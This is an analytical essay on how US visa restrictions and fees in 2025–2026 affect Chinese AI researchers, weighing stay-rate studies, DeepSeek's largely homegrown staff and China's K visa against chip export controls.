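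| End of the 60-day grace period after losing a job | Proposed | Less time for H-1B workers to find a new employer |

About 277,000 Chinese students were in the United States when Rubio announced his plan to revoke visas. His department wouldn't say which fields it would target. Two weeks later, Trump posted that Chinese students would keep their access to American universities as part of a trade deal, which APS News' *Chinese students to retain visas* (2025) described as an apparent retreat. The retreat is welcome, but a president who grants access in one trade negotiation can threaten to withdraw it in the next.

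Universities had to pay the $100,000 fee for people they hired from abroad, even though they are exempt from the H-1B cap. In the fee's first eight months, cap-exempt employers filed 91% fewer initial petitions for workers who would get their visas at a consulate, according to IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026), which summarizes a Congressional Research Service report.

Judges have disagreed about whether the fee is legal. A federal court in Washington, DC, upheld it in December 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *Year-End Immigration Alerts* (2025). In June 2026, in a suit brought by 20 states, Judge Leo Sorokin blocked the government from collecting the fee, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). An appeals court declined in July to put his order on hold, according to Raymond's *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000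 H-1B visa fee ruling* (2026). In September, Trump nonetheless extended the fee for a year. AIP's *$100,000 H-1B fee* (2026) lists another preliminary injunction from September 30, in a case that a nurses' recruitment group helped bring, and the fee was still blocked in mid-October.

By then the administration had proposed a replacement. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every petition under the cap, including those for people with advanced degrees from American universities. McKenzie (2026), in *Trump Administration Proposes New Six-figure H-1B Fee*, explains that the proposed fee relies on a different legal authority and exempts universities. It would be much worse for Chinese AI graduates than the 2025 fee, because a company would have to pay even for a graduate already working for it on OPT.

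How much worse depends on the employer. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery* (2026) assumes that a company facing a $100,000 fee will register a worker only if the hire is worth that much to it. OpenAI or Google would surely pay for a researcher they badly wanted. A startup might not, particularly since the worker can leave for another company and the rule includes no refund if the government rejects the petition. Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026) says that the administration is also considering a $100,000 fee on OPT, an earlier stage when many graduates have yet to prove themselves to an employer.

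The H-1B visa lottery also changed in February 2026 and now favors applicants whose pay is high for their occupation. Kraus objected to the proposed version because a well-paid event planner could get better odds than a junior AI engineer. That's a fair criticism, but a new PhD joining a leading AI lab probably earns enough to reach the top wage tier. The change may therefore help the researchers ChinaTalk is most concerned about but hurt graduates who take ordinary engineering jobs.

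The four-year limit will affect more AI researchers than any of the fees, because it applies while they are students. Foreign students could previously stay for as long as their degree took. In the summer of 2026 the Department of Homeland Security finalized a rule that limits each stay to four years, and American doctorates usually take longer. A Chinese student in the middle of a thesis will have to ask the government for more time, with no guarantee of getting it. In a survey Kraus cites of international students who planned to finish a PhD and stay in the US, 18% said they would "definitely" not have chosen the country under such a rule, and another 31% said they "probably" wouldn't have. People tend to exaggerate in such answers, but even if only a quarter of those who gave them meant it, the US would lose about one in eight of these students.

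## Are Chinese researchers going home, and does China need them to?

Schneider fears that if the US makes life hard enough for Chinese researchers, they will go home and work for its main rival. So far, few Chinese AI researchers who had settled in the US have gone home. China's growing share of the field comes mostly from young people who never left, and DeepSeek built its models largely with such researchers.

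### Qian Xuesen

The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen is the classic example of what Schneider fears. Schneider brought him up in an April 2025 interview about the visa crackdown, according to TBPN Digest's summary, *ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider* (2025).

Qian moved to the US in 1935, studied at MIT and Caltech, and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 the US government withdrew his security clearance because it suspected him of being a Communist. When he tried to go home, it kept him in the country for five years because of what he knew. President Eisenhower released him in 1955 in a swap for a dozen or so American pilots held since the Korean War, according to UnHerd's *Why China is winning the weapons war* (2024). Within a year Qian was the founding director of the Chinese defense ministry's missile institute. Zhou Enlai, China's premier, said that getting Qian back was enough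 to make the talks worthwhile.

The summary of Schneider's interview wrongly credits Qian with China's nuclear program too. He was known for his work on missiles and space. Other people designed the bombs, including Deng Jiaxian, who went home from Purdue in 1950 without being forced out, and Yu Min, who never studied abroad.

Qian's case shows that driving out one person can be a terrible mistake, but it is little evidence of how often that happens. In a Wilson Center paper, Wu (2024) compares him with two other US-trained scientists, the meteorologist Zhu Kezhen and Chien-Shiung Wu, a physicist who stayed in America. The paper attributes such decisions to personal circumstances, politics and the accidents of a civil war. In 1955 China had hardly anyone else who could build a missile, so Qian was nearly irreplaceable. China now trains more top-tier AI researchers than any other country,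 so one more returnee usually makes much less difference.

Schneider thinks a handful of researchers and founders will determine how technology develops over the next 30 years, according to TBPN Digest. If he is right, it matters who leaves as well as how many.

### Who has stayed

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) follows up on a MacroPolo study that Sheehan co-wrote, which sampled 675 authors from the 2019 NeurIPS conference. Of those authors, 100 were Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions. Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

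That is a loss of only about 2% a year, during a period that included proposals to ban Chinese students, prosecutions of Chinese scientists that often failed, and the pandemic. With a sample of 100, the true stay rate could plausibly be between 79% and 92%.

The 87% is close to the 90% stay rate that ChinaTalk cites for Chinese STEM doctorates, but the 90% is measured from graduation and covers every scientific field. Sheehan and Zhuang's hundred researchers were at various stages of their careers, and those with established jobs in 2019 were probably less likely to leave than someone who had just finished a PhD. New graduates may well go home at a higher rate than that group did. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that about 30% of the AI researchers in the student's circle return to China, which is one person's impression but could be right.

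Across all fields, the share of Chinese doctoral graduates who leave the US has risen from under 10% to about 17%, according to SCCEI. That increase can explain why studies have found a sharp rise in the number of Chinese scientists going home, as Sheehan and Zhuang say they have across many disciplines, even though most still stay.

Of the ten people in the 2019 sample who went back to China, two founded startups, two took leadership roles in AI at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders is Yang Zhilin, who did his PhD at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the best models that anyone can download, and many American startups build on them. Of the 87 who stayed in the US, only three have founded companies there.

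These numbers are tiny, but they give some support to Schneider's argument about a handful of people. They may also mean that people go back when someone offers them a bigger job. KrASIA reports that Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist. In 2025, ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a longtime Google researcher, to lead its AI research.

Moves like these get a lot of attention, but they don't require an exodus. The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 conference sample alone had about 1,250 Chinese-origin researchers in the US. If they leave at the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found, between 25 and 30 will go each year, which is enough to keep such moves in the news.

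### How China gains without a wave of returnees

The share of top-tier Chinese-origin researchers working in the US fell from 56% in 2019 to 21% in 2025, even though few are leaving. It fell because the field has grown enormously and most of the newcomers are in China.

Suppose that in 2019 there were 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the US and 60 in China, ignoring other countries. Over the next six years, 13 of the 100 go home. Meanwhile 600 new researchers enter the field, of whom 90 move to the US and 510 stay in China.

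| | In the US | In China | Share in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 100 | 60 | 63% |
| Go home | −13 | +13 | |
| New researchers | +90 | +510 | |
| 2025 | 177 | 583 | 23% |

The number of newcomers in this example is made up, but the starting and final US shares are close to the real ones if other countries are excluded. The US has 77% more Chinese-origin researchers than it started with, yet its share of them has fallen sharply. Keeping all 13 researchers who left would have raised the final share to only 25%, while attracting a quarter of the newcomers instead of 15% would have added 60 people.

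The Economist's analysis is consistent with this. According to City AM, nearly 70% of the researchers with first degrees from China were still there in 2025, more than double the 2019 share, and about three-fifths had continued their studies in China. Most of them therefore never needed a US student visa or persuasion to return.

The visa crackdown of 2025 can't have caused most of this, since the trend was already clear in 2022. Damien Ma of Carnegie China describes a push and a pull in The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). The push includes years of visa delays, searches of researchers' phones and laptops at the border, and a feeling of being under suspicion. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of Chinese university researchers in the US felt that the government had racially profiled them. The pull is that China now has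 companies and universities doing leading AI research. Sheehan told KrASIA that China had very few such opportunities five or ten years earlier.

Nobody has separated the two effects, and for many researchers neither was decisive. China has expanded its AI programs so much that some of the newcomers would never have considered America, however easy it was to get a visa. So ChinaTalk's fear is more plausible for eighteen-year-olds and new graduates choosing where to study than for scientists already in the United States. Even among those students and graduates, better US visa policy would win back only part of the lost share.

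### Can China manage without returnees?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave the best-known answer in a 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated. The journalist said many Chinese AI companies were obsessed with hiring from overseas and asked where DeepSeek's staff came from. Liang said the team behind V2, the model that set off a price war in China that May, had nobody who had returned from abroad. They were mostly new graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and people who had graduated a few years earlier. He conceded that the world's top 50 researchers might not be in China, but thought DeepSeek could perhaps train such people itself.

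Multi-head latent attention, one of V2's main innovations, cuts the memory a model uses to between 5% and 13% of what the common design needs. Its origin fits Liang's account, since it began as one young researcher's idea and a team then spent months getting it to work. Liang also said anyone at DeepSeek could use its chips to try something out without asking permission.

In a bracketed note beside this story, Schneider compares the young researcher to Alec Radford, who did important early work on OpenAI's GPT models. He also mentions Sholto Douglas, whom a colleague in the field credited with a large part in Google's Gemini after only a year and a half in AI. He offers them as examples of young people advancing AI algorithms without the long training that chipmaking requires, and adds that China has many such people.

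He doesn't explain the difference in detail, but it's probably due to how people learn. Someone with an idea for an algorithm can code it and get results from a small experiment within days. A chip goes through hundreds of manufacturing steps, and much of what it takes to get them right is known only from years of working in a factory.

Prodigies like Radford and Douglas are weak evidence for Schneider's claim, since both worked at labs with plenty of chips and experienced colleagues. Homegrown researchers also learn from papers written abroad, many by Chinese researchers in the US. DeepSeek could do without returnees partly because its researchers could read such papers.

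### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the careers of the people on DeepSeek's first five papers using OpenAlex, a public catalog of research. Of the 201 authors with known affiliations, 111, or 55%, had only been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covered seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145, or 53.5%, had spent their whole careers in China.

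This broadly supports Liang but contradicts him on V2. Zegart and Johnston identified a "Key Team" of 31 people who were on all five papers and so must have worked on V2. OpenAlex had affiliations for 28 of them, and half of those had spent time abroad, including eight in the US.

Liang may be right anyway, because OpenAlex seems to mix up the records of people who share a name. It lists Liang himself as moving back and forth between China and the US, while the interview describes his background as local. The American institutions it connects to DeepSeek's researchers include Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a maker of fuel cells. Mistakes like these would make the team look more international than it was. But the catalog also misses anyone who studied abroad without publishing there, which would make the team look less international. "More than half homegrown" is a reasonable estimate,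 and the data can't support anything much more precise.

Mixed-up names also cast doubt on the finding that authors with American ties are the most accomplished. These authors average 4,108 citations in the update, but a profile that merges two people adds their citations together.

Zegart and Johnston also dispute the idea that DeepSeek's researchers were inexperienced. The Key Team's median was 501 citations, compared with 338 for the authors listed on OpenAI's o1 model, though the median across all of DeepSeek's authors was only 249. But they collected the data in February 2025, after other researchers had been citing DeepSeek's papers for months. A young team that had just written several famous papers could easily have a median as high as the Key Team's.

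The choice of sample is a bigger problem for their conclusion about American policy. In the update, 70.3% of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China, which the Hoover Institution treats as evidence that the US fails to keep the people it trains. But everyone in the sample had worked on a Chinese company's papers, so it's unsurprising that most of them are in China. A study of DeepSeek's staff can't show how many of their former classmates work at American companies like Google. Sheehan and Zhuang's method, which starts with people in the US and follows them, is much better for measuring that.

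China probably doesn't need large numbers of returnees, but it can still gain a lot from a few. A returnee founded Moonshot, and Tencent chose one for its top scientific job. Someone who has worked at OpenAI knows which expensive experiments failed there, and companies rarely publish that information.

### Talent or chips?

Schneider gave talent little weight in a July 2026 interview on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*. He said that data, algorithmic innovation and the skill of each country's scientists would be roughly "a wash" between the US and China over the medium term, and that computing power would matter in the long run instead.

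He reasons that China can make up for weaker research by copying methods, stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or paying people to produce training data, but it can't get more chips by copying. ChinaTalk estimates that the rest of the world has ten or twelve times as much computing power as China, and Schneider expects a similar ratio for the next five years. The gap between the best American and Chinese models has varied much more. He put it at 18 months when ChatGPT came out, then nine, then 12, and perhaps six by that summer.

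This is hard to reconcile with his warning, 15 months earlier, that a handful of people would decide the future of technology. Both views may hold, since computing power limits how much AI a country can use, while a few exceptional people may determine what anyone invents. And if neither country now has an advantage in scientific skill, that is partly because the US has so many researchers from China, and it could change if they stopped coming. Still, anyone who accepts Schneider's 2026 view should expect visa reform to do less for America's position in AI than controls on chip exports. Liang also complained about chips in the 2024 interview, saying that money had never been DeepSeek's problem but that the bans on shipping advanced chips were.

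### Recruiting foreigners

China also wants foreign researchers. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa for young science and technology graduates from abroad, who don't need an employer to invite them. The timing looked clever, because Trump had announced the $100,000 H-1B fee less than two weeks earlier.

Many Chinese people were furious about the visa. Youth unemployment was nearly 19%, and social media users asked why the government was inviting foreign graduates when Chinese ones couldn't find work. Some of the comments were openly racist, particularly toward Indians. State media defended the visa and insisted it wasn't an immigration program.

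A year later, a New York Times report concluded that China was struggling to recruit foreign AI researchers. It included a ratio of 30 to 1, which news outlets have described in different ways. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprint, says that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the US in 2025, one "made the opposite journey". IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes the one as a researcher moving from the US to China, which makes the ratio sound like a count of returnees.

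The ratio most likely compares people with Chinese first degrees who work in the US with people with American first degrees who work in China. The Carnegie Endowment's sample has about 1,250 people in the first group, so the ratio implies about 42 in the second. That number would fit the sample's other figures, which show 155 people with American first degrees working abroad and 118 people with foreign first degrees working in China. On this reading, the ratio doesn't measure moves made in 2025, and it excludes returnees like Yang Zhilin, whose first degree is from Tsinghua.

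Even 42 probably overstates China's appeal to Americans, because a Chinese citizen who went to college in Michigan and then moved home would count toward the 42.

The ratio also can't show whether the K visa works, because researchers submitted their papers for the 2025 conference in May, five months before the visa existed. IANS reports a similar caution that the data may not yet reflect the effects of recent US visa restrictions and research cuts. The figures do show that China's earlier efforts attracted very few foreigners. Nearly all of China's top-tier researchers took their first degree there, and the K visa would have to bring in a great many people to change that.
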